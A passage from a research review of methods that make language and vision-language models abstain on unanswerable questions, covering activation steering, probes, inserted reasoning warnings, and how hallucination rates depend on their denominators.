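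The choice of components matters, because a network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit averaged 69.4%, no better than the unmodified models. Logistic regression on the same features gained 10.6 points, so a simple classifier is enough for most of the gain. MERA, a method that combines activation steering with calibrated abstention, averaged about 61%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the network on two datasets absent from its training, and it beat the unmodified models by 6.9 points on average. This suggests that the models have usable information about whether a question is answerable, and that a program can use it better than the models do. The network learned from labelled examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, and it doesn't change what the model writes. The experiments don't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, the only errors possible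 in the DeepMind test.

### Steering selected features in vision-language models

Steering can be more selective if its strength depends on the input. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, which answers questions about images, using directions from a sparse autoencoder like the one described earlier. They built training questions that couldn't be answered from the image, for example by pairing a question with the wrong image or asking about an absent object. They then selected features that were much more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" than when it correctly answered, and features with the opposite pattern.

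The steering vector adds the abstention directions and subtracts the commitment directions:

h′ = h + g(x) α (Σ abstention directions − Σ commitment directions)

The sums cover the top three features of each kind. The gate g(x) ranges from 0 to 1 and is larger when the abstention features are already active, so the steering strength depends on the question. Steering applies only while the model processes the prompt.

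Hasanov and colleagues compared this with three simpler ways of encouraging abstention: adding a fixed amount to the score of the "Unanswerable" option (a logit bias), steering with ordinary activations instead of sparse features (dense steering), and prompting the model to abstain when evidence is insufficient. The next table gives results on UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images.

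| Method | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Prompt to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Logit bias | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Dense steering | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
| Feature steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

The harmonic mean is low if either of the other two figures is low, so it penalises a model that abstains on everything. The logit bias changes only how likely the model is to choose the abstain option, and the Gemma experiment lacked this comparison. Feature steering correctly declined seven points more of the unanswerable questions than the logit bias did, at almost the same accuracy on answerable ones. This is evidence that steering can do more than make one option more likely. The sparse features seem to add little, since dense steering came within half a point of feature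 steering on the harmonic mean.

Results on a second benchmark, MM-UPD, depended on why a question was unanswerable. MM-UPD pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable version and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. When the question didn't match the image, feature steering raised the score from 53.4% to 57.6%, the best result of any method, while the logit bias lowered it to 39.6%. When the answer options didn't fit the question, steering raised the score from 37.2% to 45.5%, but the prompt alone raised it to 50.5%. Combining steering with the prompt raised it to 55.5%.

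Steering was weakest when the question made sense but the correct answer was missing from the list. It scored 30.2%, below the logit bias at 37.5% and the best uncertainty measure at 41.3%. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the features mainly detect a mismatch between the parts of the prompt. Here the question and image do match, and the model has to work out the answer to detect that it is missing.

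Hasanov and colleagues found a similar limit in text. They selected features on unanswerable mathematics problems and used them to steer Qwen3.5-2B on other mathematics problems. The share of unanswerable problems it declined rose from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. On MuSiQue, where the model has to combine several facts from supplied documents, steering lowered the harmonic mean from 61.1% to 59.9%. They think that features read at the end of the prompt don't detect a missing fact, because its absence becomes apparent only once the model tries to connect the others.

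## Why doubt in a reasoning trace may not lead to abstention

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, so it has many chances to detect that a question has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that such models often express doubt in the trace but still give a definite answer. Researchers have since examined whether the models fail to detect the problem or detect it and answer anyway. The most detailed evidence comes from text-based math problems. Two other studies use vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video.

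### Invented facts and unfinished traces

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The test used the altered competition problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Some problems lack a necessary condition, some contain an impossible one, and some omit the question. In one, the model must evaluate an expression containing the symbol ⊗, which is not defined.

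The prompt told the models to use only the information in the problem, and to reply "I don't know" if it was insufficient or the problem was unsolvable. R1-Distill-Llama-8B replied "I don't know" on only 16.9% of the unanswerable test problems. On 27.8% it invented the missing information. For example, one model added a $9.99 handling charge that wasn't in the problem. On the other 55.3% it reached the token limit before finishing. Liu and colleagues call this "cognitive fixation", in which the model keeps returning to the same ideas, often after writing that information is missing.

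The paper reports a limit of 10,000 tokens, but if 55% of this model's traces had reached it, the average trace would have been at least 5,500 tokens long, not 5,088. The limit in this test may therefore have been lower. With more tokens, some unfinished traces might have ended in abstention and others in an invented answer.

### Asking for an answer partway through

To find out whether the models had noticed the flaw, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed traces, stopping the unfinished ones at each "wait" and the ones with invented answers at each paragraph break. At each stop they inserted a "Final Answer" heading and an open answer box to make the model answer at once. The model could then give a correct "I don't know" in more than half of the unfinished traces and in a smaller share of the traces with invented answers. When asked at the same points why the problem was unanswerable,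 the models often gave the right reason.

This test probably overstates what the models had noticed. It appears to count a problem as a success if the model abstains at any one of its stopping points, and a long trace has many. A model with only a 5% chance of writing "I don't know" at each of 20 stops would do so at least once in 64% of traces:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The request for a reason also reveals that the problem is unanswerable. A correct reply shows that the model can find the flaw once told there is one, which is easier than noticing it unprompted. Running the same test on answerable problems would show how often a model gives up or invents a flaw.

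Linear probes avoid this problem because they don't involve questioning the model. Liu and colleagues trained them on traces from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes use the output of the attention heads at one layer, and their predictions are averages over all the tokens so far. Accuracy rose as the trace went on and mostly exceeded 80% by the end, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes also worked on UMWP, a set of simpler word problems not used in training, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.97. The activations therefore contain information about answerability, though late in a trace the probes may partly be detecting doubts that the model has already written.

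### Inserting a warning into the trace

Liu and colleagues used the probe to decide when to intervene. While the model reasons, a program divides the trace into segments at words such as "wait" and checks the probe's estimate of the probability that the problem is unanswerable after each segment. If the estimate passes a threshold (0.6 on the competition problems and 0.5 on UMWP), the program inserts an instruction into the trace. The instruction tells the model not to make unstated assumptions, that information may be missing, and to stop and write "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything missing or undefined. An early exit also cuts off unnecessary reasoning.

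The method reads the model's activations without editing them and changes its behaviour by inserting text, so it is a well-timed prompt rather than activation steering. The table shows results before and after the intervention on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable competition problems.

| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Never finished | Answerable problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
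| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 27.8% → 15.7% | 55.3% → 23.4% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 25.0% → 14.8% | 53.9% → 11.3% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 25.0% → 15.9% | 38.0% → 9.9% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 16.6% → 12.4% | 36.3% → 12.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 17.9% → 9.5% | 27.8% → 12.3% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

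Abstention rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. Most of the new abstentions replaced traces that would never have finished. Invented answers, the failure most likely to mislead a user, fell by only 4 to 12 points. The abstentions were usually well founded, since R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave the correct reason on 53.2% of unanswerable problems, up from 14.4%.

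The inserted instruction was essential. With the early exit alone, all five models invented answers more often than with no intervention. In Qwen3-8B, the share of invented answers rose from 16.6% to 30.3%.

The probe also helped time the instruction. Liu and colleagues compared it with a rule that inserted the same instruction as soon as the model wrote "I don't know" at a stopping point. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 73.9% of the unanswerable problems with the probe and 41.6% with the rule, with almost the same accuracy on answerable ones. On UMWP, however, the rule produced more abstention than the probe in Qwen3-8B (91.3% against 87.3%), though accuracy was 3.7 points lower. A useful further control would be to insert the instruction at a random point, or at the start of every trace.

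Every condition included permission to say "I don't know", so the experiment can't measure how much that permission helps. But permission wasn't enough for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which failed to abstain on 83% of the unanswerable problems.

### Noticing a gap and acting on it

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured noticing and abstaining separately. They gave two text reasoning models questions in mathematics, science, history and medicine with necessary information missing. A language model judge read each trace and decided whether it recognised that something was missing. If a model never abstains without recognising this, then

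Pr(abstain) = Pr(detect) × Pr(abstain | detect)

The assumption seems safe, since five annotators checked 200 abstentions and found that every abstention identified the gap. The table gives the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

| Method | Detected the gap | Abstained | Abstained after detecting | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 91.8% |
| Prompt to check the information first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 89.1% |
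| Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 90.3% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 86.8% |

Without the prompt, the model recognised the gap in 45.3% of traces and abstained in 41.1% of those. The prompt mainly made the model more likely to abstain once it had recognised a gap. If the prompt had changed only detection, abstention would have risen to 23% (0.565 × 0.411). If it had changed only abstention after detection, abstention would have risen to 42% (0.453 × 0.933). Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking responded in the same way, with abstention after detection rising from 40.0% to 90.4%.

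Besides permitting abstention, however, the prompt told the model to check for missing information, state any gap explicitly, and otherwise answer in as few tokens as possible. The average response to the unanswerable questions fell from about 2,600 tokens to 700, which left the model less room to raise a doubt and then drop it.

Judge-Then-Solve uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model write a verdict on whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model nearly always abstains after detecting an unanswerable question, partly because the reward requires the trace to end after an "unanswerable" verdict. The training also reduced the share of answerable questions that the model answered from 100% to 92.4%.

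### Doubt about video evidence

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on simulated physics videos. Each answerable "control" item has an unanswerable partner, in which a wall hides the outcome, the clip ends too early, or the question makes no sense. The standard prompt describes the model as part of a robot and asks for a final answer. A second version adds an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient.

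That one added instruction raised abstention on unanswerable items from 29% to 74% for Qwen3-VL Think and from 30% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy on control items changed by one percentage point or less, and unnecessary abstention rose to only 5.5% and 4.2%, respectively. Because the rest of the prompt stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of permission to abstain better than the mathematics experiments do.

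For each model, Pramono and colleagues also looked for doubt in about 100 responses that answered an unanswerable question. In the three reasoning models whose traces they examined, 17% to 24% of these responses had doubt in the trace that was missing from the answer. The sample excludes every response that abstained, so these percentages don't measure how often doubt appears across all traces.

Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained 4 to 13 points more often with reasoning than without it, and doubt appeared in 20% of its failures. Qwen3-VL Think had the highest rate of doubt, 24%, but abstained 1 to 14 points less often than the matching non-reasoning model. Pramono and colleagues conclude that Gemini turns doubt into abstention and that Qwen overrides it. The abstention rates fit this account, but the doubt rates can't confirm it, because they were measured only in failures, which exclude any trace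 where doubt led to abstention. A direct test would follow Gu and colleagues and count doubts in all traces, including those that end in abstention.

### Trace length and entropy as warning signs

If a model doesn't abstain by itself, a program can withhold answers that follow a suspicious trace. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) tested this with vision-language models on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. It mainly compares Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct.

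In the Instruct model, the entropy of the answer tokens separated wrong "yes" answers from right ones well, with an AUROC of 0.899. In the Thinking model the figure was 0.492, about the same as chance. One explanation is that the trace has already settled the matter when the model comes to write its answer. For a question x, trace z and answer a, conditioning on the trace can only lower entropy on average:

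H(a | x, z) ≤ H(a | x)

An answer that merely repeats the conclusion of the trace will have low entropy even if that conclusion is wrong.

The trace still helped predict wrong "yes" answers. Its average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.647 and its length 0.710, with longer traces more likely to end in a wrong "yes", though these figures rest on only 34 such answers. The answer also doesn't lose its signal in every reasoning model. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, answer entropy still reached 0.716 and trace entropy 0.759.

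Singal then used trace length to decide which answers to withhold:

| Model and rule | Coverage | Accuracy among answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, unclear replies counted as wrong | 100% | 71.0% |
| Thinking, unclear replies removed | 77.9% | 91.1% |
| Thinking, longest 20% of traces also removed | 62.7% | 93.8% |
| Instruct, no rule | 100% | 87.4% |
| Instruct, highest 37% of answer entropy removed | 63.0% | 96.7% |

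Most of the rise from 71.0% to 93.8% comes from no longer counting replies without a clear "yes" or "no" as errors. Withholding the answers with the longest traces lost about four correct answers for each error avoided. That is better than withholding answers at random, which would lose about ten, but the non-reasoning model was more accurate at the same coverage. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a trace.

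Trace length is hard to use as a general rule because harder questions produce longer traces. When Singal applied the same length threshold to a harder set of visual questions, coverage dropped to 23.2%. An entropy threshold transferred better, with 45.5% coverage and 91.0% accuracy.

### Steering abstention

Text insertion and withholding do not directly edit the model's activations. Pramono and colleagues also edited activations, but in models that answer without a reasoning trace. They built a difference-of-means vector from unanswerable and control items, then added it at one layer while the model answered a different set of questions. In Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct, this raised abstention on control items from 11% to 60% when the prompt allowed "I don't know".

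Those new abstentions were all mistakes, because the control items have answers. The experiment shows that the direction can cause abstention, but not that it improves the model's judgement about when to abstain. Pramono and colleagues added the vector on control items and subtracted it on unanswerable ones. A deployed system couldn't choose the sign that way without already knowing which questions had answers.

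The prompt also limited the effect of steering in some models. Under the standard prompt, steering at the same strength raised Qwen's abstention on control items only from 0% to 1%. The prompt blocked part of the effect in Gemma 4 E4B and none of it in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, which abstained on about half of the control items under either prompt when steered.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) steered abstention in Qwen3-4B, a text model, using its thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering. They built pairs of questions from shared templates that differed only in the part that should trigger abstention. In one pair, the question is who wrote a novel, which is real in one version and made up in the other. Other pairs contrast ambiguous questions with clear ones, or harmful requests with harmless ones. For each type of pair, the steering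 vector is the average difference between the two versions' activations at the last token of the question, before the model starts reasoning.

Adding a vector at some middle layers raised abstention on ambiguous questions and questions about fictional things, and subtracting it lowered abstention. Random vectors had no clear effect. But adding the vectors also raised abstention on answerable questions, and Itai and colleagues didn't measure whether the remaining answers were correct. As in the experiments without reasoning, a fixed vector mainly changes how often the model abstains.

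The printed traces suggest that the vector acts early. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the unsteered model wrote a confident false account in its trace and repeated it in the answer. With the ambiguity vector added, the model wrote in its trace that there were several bills, then replied by asking which one the user meant. In this example, steering changed whether the model noticed the problem, rather than whether it acted on a doubt it already had. The effects at each layer were also nearly the same with thinking switched off (the two patterns had correlations of 0.93 and 0.94), which is consistent with the vector changing how the model reads the question.

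Steering aimed at one kind of refusal can also affect another. The vector for harmful requests was slightly aligned with the one for missing knowledge, with a cosine of 0.19, whereas random directions would typically be within about 0.02 of zero. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the harmful-request vector, the model invented an actress for a fictional film character it had said it didn't recognise.

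### Four explanations for the gap

The signal that a question is unanswerable may be too weak. Liu and colleagues favour this explanation because the models wrote "I don't know" less often, and with lower token probabilities, at the stopping points of failed traces than at those of successful ones. The explanation fits traces that never mention missing information, but it is less convincing when the trace plainly states that information is missing and the model answers anyway.

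The signal may instead arrive too late, after the model has settled on an approach or an answer. Consistent with this, probe accuracy rises during the trace, and Judge-Then-Solve works by moving the judgement to the start. This delay would be across tokens, unlike the late shift across layers that Nguyen and colleagues found in direct answers. But if the models only needed more time, longer reasoning should help, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that it didn't.

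Training may also have taught the models to give a final answer whatever the trace contains. Hasanov and colleagues point out that standard training often rewards producing answers, which can bias a model towards committing to one. The invented answers that followed an early exit fit this explanation. So does the rise in abstention after detection from 41% to 81% once reinforcement learning rewarded abstaining.

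Finally, models may answer despite their doubt because the prompt requires an answer. This has the strongest direct support, since changing the prompt sharply raised abstention in both text and vision-language reasoning models. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the models Liu and colleagues tested were explicitly allowed to abstain and often didn't.

The evidence is consistent with models having learned a tendency to answer, which a clear enough instruction can often override. This would explain much of the gap between noticing that information is missing and abstaining, but failures to notice need a separate remedy. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected missing information in only 45.3% of cases, so acting on every detection would not have raised its abstention rate above that.

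Researchers could separate the explanations by taking traces up to the sentence that first notes the gap, and continuing each one under different conditions:

| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | Strengthen the direction that separates unanswerable from answerable problems | Abstention rises on unanswerable problems but hardly at all on answerable ones |
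| Late signal | Move the sentence that notes the gap to the start of the trace | The model abstains when the sentence comes early but not when it comes late |
| Habit of finishing | Add a vector built from traces that noted a gap and abstained, minus traces that noted a gap and answered | Abstention rises although the probe's estimate of answerability stays the same |
| Demanding prompt | Keep the trace and replace the prompt with one that permits abstention | Abstention rises without any change to the trace so far |

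The prompt swap is the easiest to run, and it would resolve an ambiguity in the results of Gu and colleagues, whose prompt changed both the trace and the final decision. The vector for the habit of finishing is the most informative use of steering. The model notices the gap in both sets of traces used to compute this vector, so the vector should mostly represent what the model does next, unlike one computed by contrasting answerable and unanswerable questions.

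### One vector over thousands of tokens

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma picked one of five numbered options in a single step. The steered and unsteered runs had the same text before that choice, so any difference in the output came from the edited activations.

A reasoning trace removes that control. Once steering changes one token, the model continues from different text, and later activations differ for that reason as well as because of the vector. The chance of abstaining on a question x is a sum over possible traces z:

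Pr(abstain | x) = Σ Pr(z | x) Pr(abstain | x, z)

Steering throughout the response can change both which trace the model writes and what the model does at the end of a given trace. A higher abstention rate alone isn't enough to tell which of these changed.

Small effects also accumulate over a long trace. Suppose that at each token a model has a 0.01% chance of starting a sentence that ends in abstention. Over 2,000 tokens, it will do so in about 18% of traces. If steering raises the chance at each token to 0.03%, the share rises to about 45%. The vector would seem to have a large effect, even though it only made the model slightly more likely to abstain at each token, whether or not anything was wrong.

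The vector's meaning may also change during the reasoning trace. Itai and colleagues computed theirs at the end of the question, where it may represent an unfamiliar name or an ambiguous phrase. Steering with the same vector in the middle of a calculation could make the model doubt a correct step or stop sooner. In a model that often runs out of tokens, stopping sooner would by itself change the abstention rate.

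Exchanging traces between conditions would separate the two terms in the sum. Researchers could let the unsteered model answer after a steered trace, and steer only the answer after an unsteered trace. If abstention rises only in the first case, the vector works by changing the reasoning. If it rises only in the second, the vector acts on the final decision, where a model that has already noticed the gap fails to abstain.

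## Effects of uncertainty steering on hallucination

A model can give fewer confident wrong answers by abstaining, hedging or answering correctly. Many studies combine these outcomes in a single hallucination rate, so two methods with the same rate can differ greatly in how many correct answers they lose. The most complete results on steering come from Ji and colleagues, who tested instruct models that answer short factual questions without a reasoning trace.

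### The verbal uncertainty feature

Ji and colleagues wanted the doubt a model expresses to match its internal uncertainty. They first looked for a direction that controls expressed doubt, which they call the verbal uncertainty feature. The models were instructed to hedge when unsure and answered questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA, each question several times. Llama 3.1 70B scored the doubt in each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged the scores for each question.

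The feature is a difference-of-means vector like those described earlier, built from questions that scored at least 0.9 for doubt and questions that scored at most 0.05. Each layer from about the middle of the model onwards has its own vector.

Because of these cut-offs, the vector mostly contrasts questions the model declines with questions it answers firmly. In the examples from the judge's prompt, an answer with "I think" has a doubt of 0.2, a much more hesitant answer has 0.4, and "I don't know" has 1. A question can therefore average 0.9 only if the model abstains on nearly every attempt, and most hedged answers fall between the two groups.

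Adding the vector increased the doubt expressed in answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and subtracting it reduced that doubt. To check that the result didn't depend on the judge, Ji and colleagues built a second vector by comparing answers with stock phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". The second vector pointed in a similar direction to the first and also changed the amount of doubt.

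### Setting the strength from semantic entropy

Mechanistic Uncertainty Calibration, the steering method that Ji and colleagues built on this feature, chooses a strength for each question x:

α(x) = clip(SE(x) / ln N − VU(x), 0, α_max)

SE is the semantic entropy of N = 10 sampled answers, and VU is the doubt score. Dividing by ln N, the highest possible entropy, puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. The clip function sets negative values to 0 and values above α_max to α_max.

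In the earlier example, the ten answers split between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne had an entropy of 0.90, which is 0.39 after dividing by ln 10. If the model's doubt score is 0.05, the steering strength is 0.39 − 0.05 = 0.34. A model that already abstains isn't steered, because its doubt score is near 1. Since the strength is never negative, the method can't make a model sound more confident.

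The formula also applies no steering when a model repeats the same wrong answer. Asked for a third divided by a half, one model mistook "a third" for 3 and answered 6 instead of two-thirds. Most of its ten samples made the same mistake. Its semantic entropy was zero, so the formula gives a steering strength of zero.

A logistic regression can also limit steering to questions it flags as likely hallucinations, based on semantic entropy and the doubt score. Adding the doubt score to semantic entropy raised this detector's AUROC from 0.712 to 0.757 for Llama 8B on PopQA. Part of that gain may come from predicting abstention, because the evaluation counts every abstention as "not hallucinated".

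The published settings don't quite fit the formula. The gap between two numbers from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1, yet α_max is 3.0 for Qwen and 4.0 for Llama 70B. Ji and colleagues probably rescaled the gap for these models.

Depending on its strength, the same steering vector can make the model hedge a correct answer or abstain instead of giving it. In one example, the model was asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East River. Without steering, it correctly said the Harlem River. At strengths of 0.14 and 0.70, it gave the same answer but said it was uncertain. At 1.4, it said it was unable to verify the name.

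### Results by model and dataset

The table gives each outcome as a percentage of all questions. Nearly all wrong answers before steering were confident, so one column covers both wrong answers and confident wrong answers. Arrows link the values before and after steering.

| Model | Questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong, before | Confident and wrong, after | All wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
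| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 71.3 → 70.6 | 5.4 → 8.2 | 23.3 | 19.0 | 21.2 |
| | NQ-Open | 50.7 → 47.7 | 9.1 → 19.6 | 40.2 | 26.2 | 32.7 |
| | PopQA | 23.5 → 21.0 | 42.8 → 55.8 | 33.7 | 21.6 | 23.2 |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 67.9 → 67.0 | 1.9 → 6.2 | 30.2 | 19.7 | 26.8 |
| | NQ-Open | 41.7 → 39.4 | 6.1 → 13.7 | 52.2 | 40.8 | 46.9 |
| | PopQA | 26.4 → 23.9 | 15.4 → 43.6 | 58.2 | 26.7 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 58.6 → 58.1 | 3.5 → 7.5 | 37.9 | 23.4 | 34.4 |
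| | NQ-Open | 30.4 → 30.1 | 8.0 → 13.4 | 61.6 | 46.8 | 56.5 |
| | PopQA | 18.1 → 16.4 | 37.1 → 45.3 | 44.8 | 33.6 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | TriviaQA | 87.0 → 86.8 | 0.9 → 1.4 | 12.1 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| | NQ-Open | 60.8 → 59.5 | 3.5 → 6.5 | 35.7 | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| | PopQA | 44.6 → 42.4 | 14.0 → 22.4 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 35.2 |

Confident hallucinations fell in all 12 cases. Averaged over datasets, the relative reduction was 38% for Mistral, 31% for Llama 8B, 28% for Qwen and 21% for Llama 70B. Correct answers also fell in every case, by 0.2 to 3.0 percentage points.

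The averages for Llama 8B account for every answer:

| Outcome | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.5% | 46.4% | −2.1 |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% | −10.1 |
| Wrong but hedged | about 0% | 3.4% | +3.4 |
| Abstained | 19.1% | 27.9% | +8.8 |

About two-thirds of the drop in confident hallucinations (6.7 points) comes from wrong answers becoming abstentions, and the other third (3.4 points) from wrong answers gaining hedges. Another 2.1 points of new abstentions replaced correct answers. These are net changes, so steering may have corrected a few answers, but the results don't show any corrections, and the total number of correct answers fell.

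The balance between hedging and abstention differs between models. Qwen's confident hallucinations fell by 13.5 points on average, but its wrong answers fell by only 5.0, so most of its improvement came from hedging. In Mistral, abstention accounts for 11.5 points of the 17.8-point drop.

Ji's method was fairly selective in removing wrong answers. Llama 8B lost about 0.3 correct answers for each wrong one it avoided, compared with 1.5 if answers had been withheld at random. With a fixed vector on multiple-choice questions, Gemma lost about one correct answer for each wrong one it avoided. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but Ji's method uses semantic entropy, which provides information about individual questions that a fixed vector lacks.

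Noise in semantic entropy explains some of the lost correct answers. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, the model named the right horse in each printed sample but varied the jockey and the winning time. The clustering treated these as different answers, so entropy reached 1.83 out of a maximum of 2.30. After steering, the model declined to answer. This problem would probably be worse for longer answers, which contain more incidental details.

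Ji and colleagues also report that, with steering, the average correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy rose from 0.34 to 0.55 for Llama 8B. Some of this increase follows from the design, because semantic entropy sets the steering strength. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison of expressed doubt with correctness would be.

### How much the direction matters

Ji and colleagues tested whether the direction itself mattered by replacing the vector in Llama 8B with random ones, keeping the strengths and detector the same. In another test, they kept the uncertainty vector but estimated both uncertainties with linear probes instead of sampling ten answers. The table shows confident hallucinations as a share of all questions.

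| Questions | No steering | Random vectors | Uncertainty vector | Uncertainty vector with probe estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% | 22.3% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% | 29.7% |

On TriviaQA, random vectors achieved about three-quarters of the uncertainty vector's reduction in hallucination. They fell short by 1.1 points, or about 11 questions out of 1,000. On NQ-Open and PopQA, they achieved only 36% and 40% of the reduction. The vector's direction clearly matters on those two datasets, but the TriviaQA result is weak evidence that it does.

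Random vectors hardly changed the average doubt in incorrect responses, so they seem to reduce confident hallucinations in some other way, perhaps by disrupting the original answer and leading to a different one. Ji and colleagues don't report accuracy or abstention rates for this control, which would help to settle the question.

Choosing when to steer also mattered a great deal. On TriviaQA and PopQA, random vectors with sampled uncertainties did better than the uncertainty vector with probe estimates. Probe estimates take less compute than sampling, but they kept most of the benefit only on NQ-Open. A vector built from TriviaQA alone did almost as well on the other two datasets as one built from all three, so the direction seems to transfer more easily than the estimates of when to use it.

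### How the denominator changes the rate

Let C, W and A be the shares of all questions that a model answers correctly, answers wrongly and abstains on. A "hallucination rate" can then mean any of the following:

- W, the share of all questions with wrong answers. Ji and colleagues use this, with a separate version for confident wrong answers.
- W / (C + W), the risk measure defined earlier, which covers only answered questions.
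- W / (W + A), the share of questions without a correct answer on which the model gives a wrong one.

The next table applies these to Llama 8B's averages. Its last column shows what would happen if a program withheld answers at random until the model's coverage matched the steered model's.

| Rate | No steering | Steered | Random withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers / all questions | 32.4% | 22.3% | 28.9% |
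| Wrong answers / all questions | 32.4% | 25.7% | 28.9% |
| Wrong answers / answered questions | 40.0% | 35.6% | 40.0% |
| Wrong answers / questions not answered correctly | 62.9% | 47.9% | 50.9% |

The last rate falls by 15 points with steering, but withholding answers at random would lower it by 12. The rate improves whenever a model abstains more, even if it can't tell which answers are wrong. The share of given answers that are wrong avoids this problem, but it doesn't count the correct answers the model withholds.

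The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports a rate of the last kind in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), describing it as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the correct answer to a factual question. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) gave 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, up from 4% for the slightly older Gemini 4 Argon.

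These percentages are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model either got wrong or abstained on. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong and abstains on 4, while another gets 40 right, gets 6 wrong and abstains on 54. Both give six wrong answers, but their rates are 60% and 10%. In the November test, only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's 59% applies to fewer questions than the same rate would in a less accurate model.

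The rate also depends on the questions. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy from the AA-Omniscience test and added new ones, so older rates are not directly comparable with newer ones. The firm's overall index scores accuracy separately and gives it twice the weight of avoiding hallucination, which partly offsets the advantage of abstaining on every question.

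### CASAL: training the effect into the weights

Ji's method needs ten sampled answers per question for its best results, and it edits activations whenever the detector flags a question. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) avoid both costs with CASAL, short for Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning, which trains a model to produce the steered activations itself:

1. The model answers each training question ten times. A question is "known" if at least seven answers are correct and "unknown" if at least seven are wrong.
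2. The difference between the mean activations of the two groups gives a steering vector. Adding it to activations for unknown questions, and its opposite to those for known questions, gives a target activation t for each question.
3. Training changes part of one layer to minimise |t − h|², where h is the layer's activation at the last token of the question. The retrained layer then replaces the original.

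Only training requires labels. Afterwards, the layer itself must distinguish known from unknown questions, so no one has to choose the steering direction for each new question.

Yang and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of unknown questions that the model answers wrongly. Training with CASAL on one part of PopQA lowered the rate on another part from 74.4% to 23.4%. Training on TriviaQA questions with Wikipedia sources lowered it from 50.7% to 32.4% on questions with web sources. Three standard fine-tuning methods reached similar rates (24% to 25% on PopQA), so CASAL's main advantage is efficiency. It matched their results with 640 training examples instead of 12,800 and used about a thirtieth of the computation per token.

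The rate covers only unknown questions, so it excludes errors on known ones. On PopQA's known questions, abstention rose slightly, from 18.2% to 19.1%, while accuracy fell from 91.1% to 84.3%. Abstention and accuracy add up to more than 100% both before and after, so accuracy must cover only the questions the model answered. On that reading, wrong answers rose from about 7% to 13% of known questions, and correct answers fell from about 75% to 68%.

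CASAL still looks useful on PopQA. If half the questions were known and half unknown, wrong answers would fall from about 41% to 18% of the total. The benefit would shrink if the model already knew most of the answers. Questions the model answered correctly four to six times out of ten belong to neither group, so the results leave out the cases where deciding whether to abstain is hardest.

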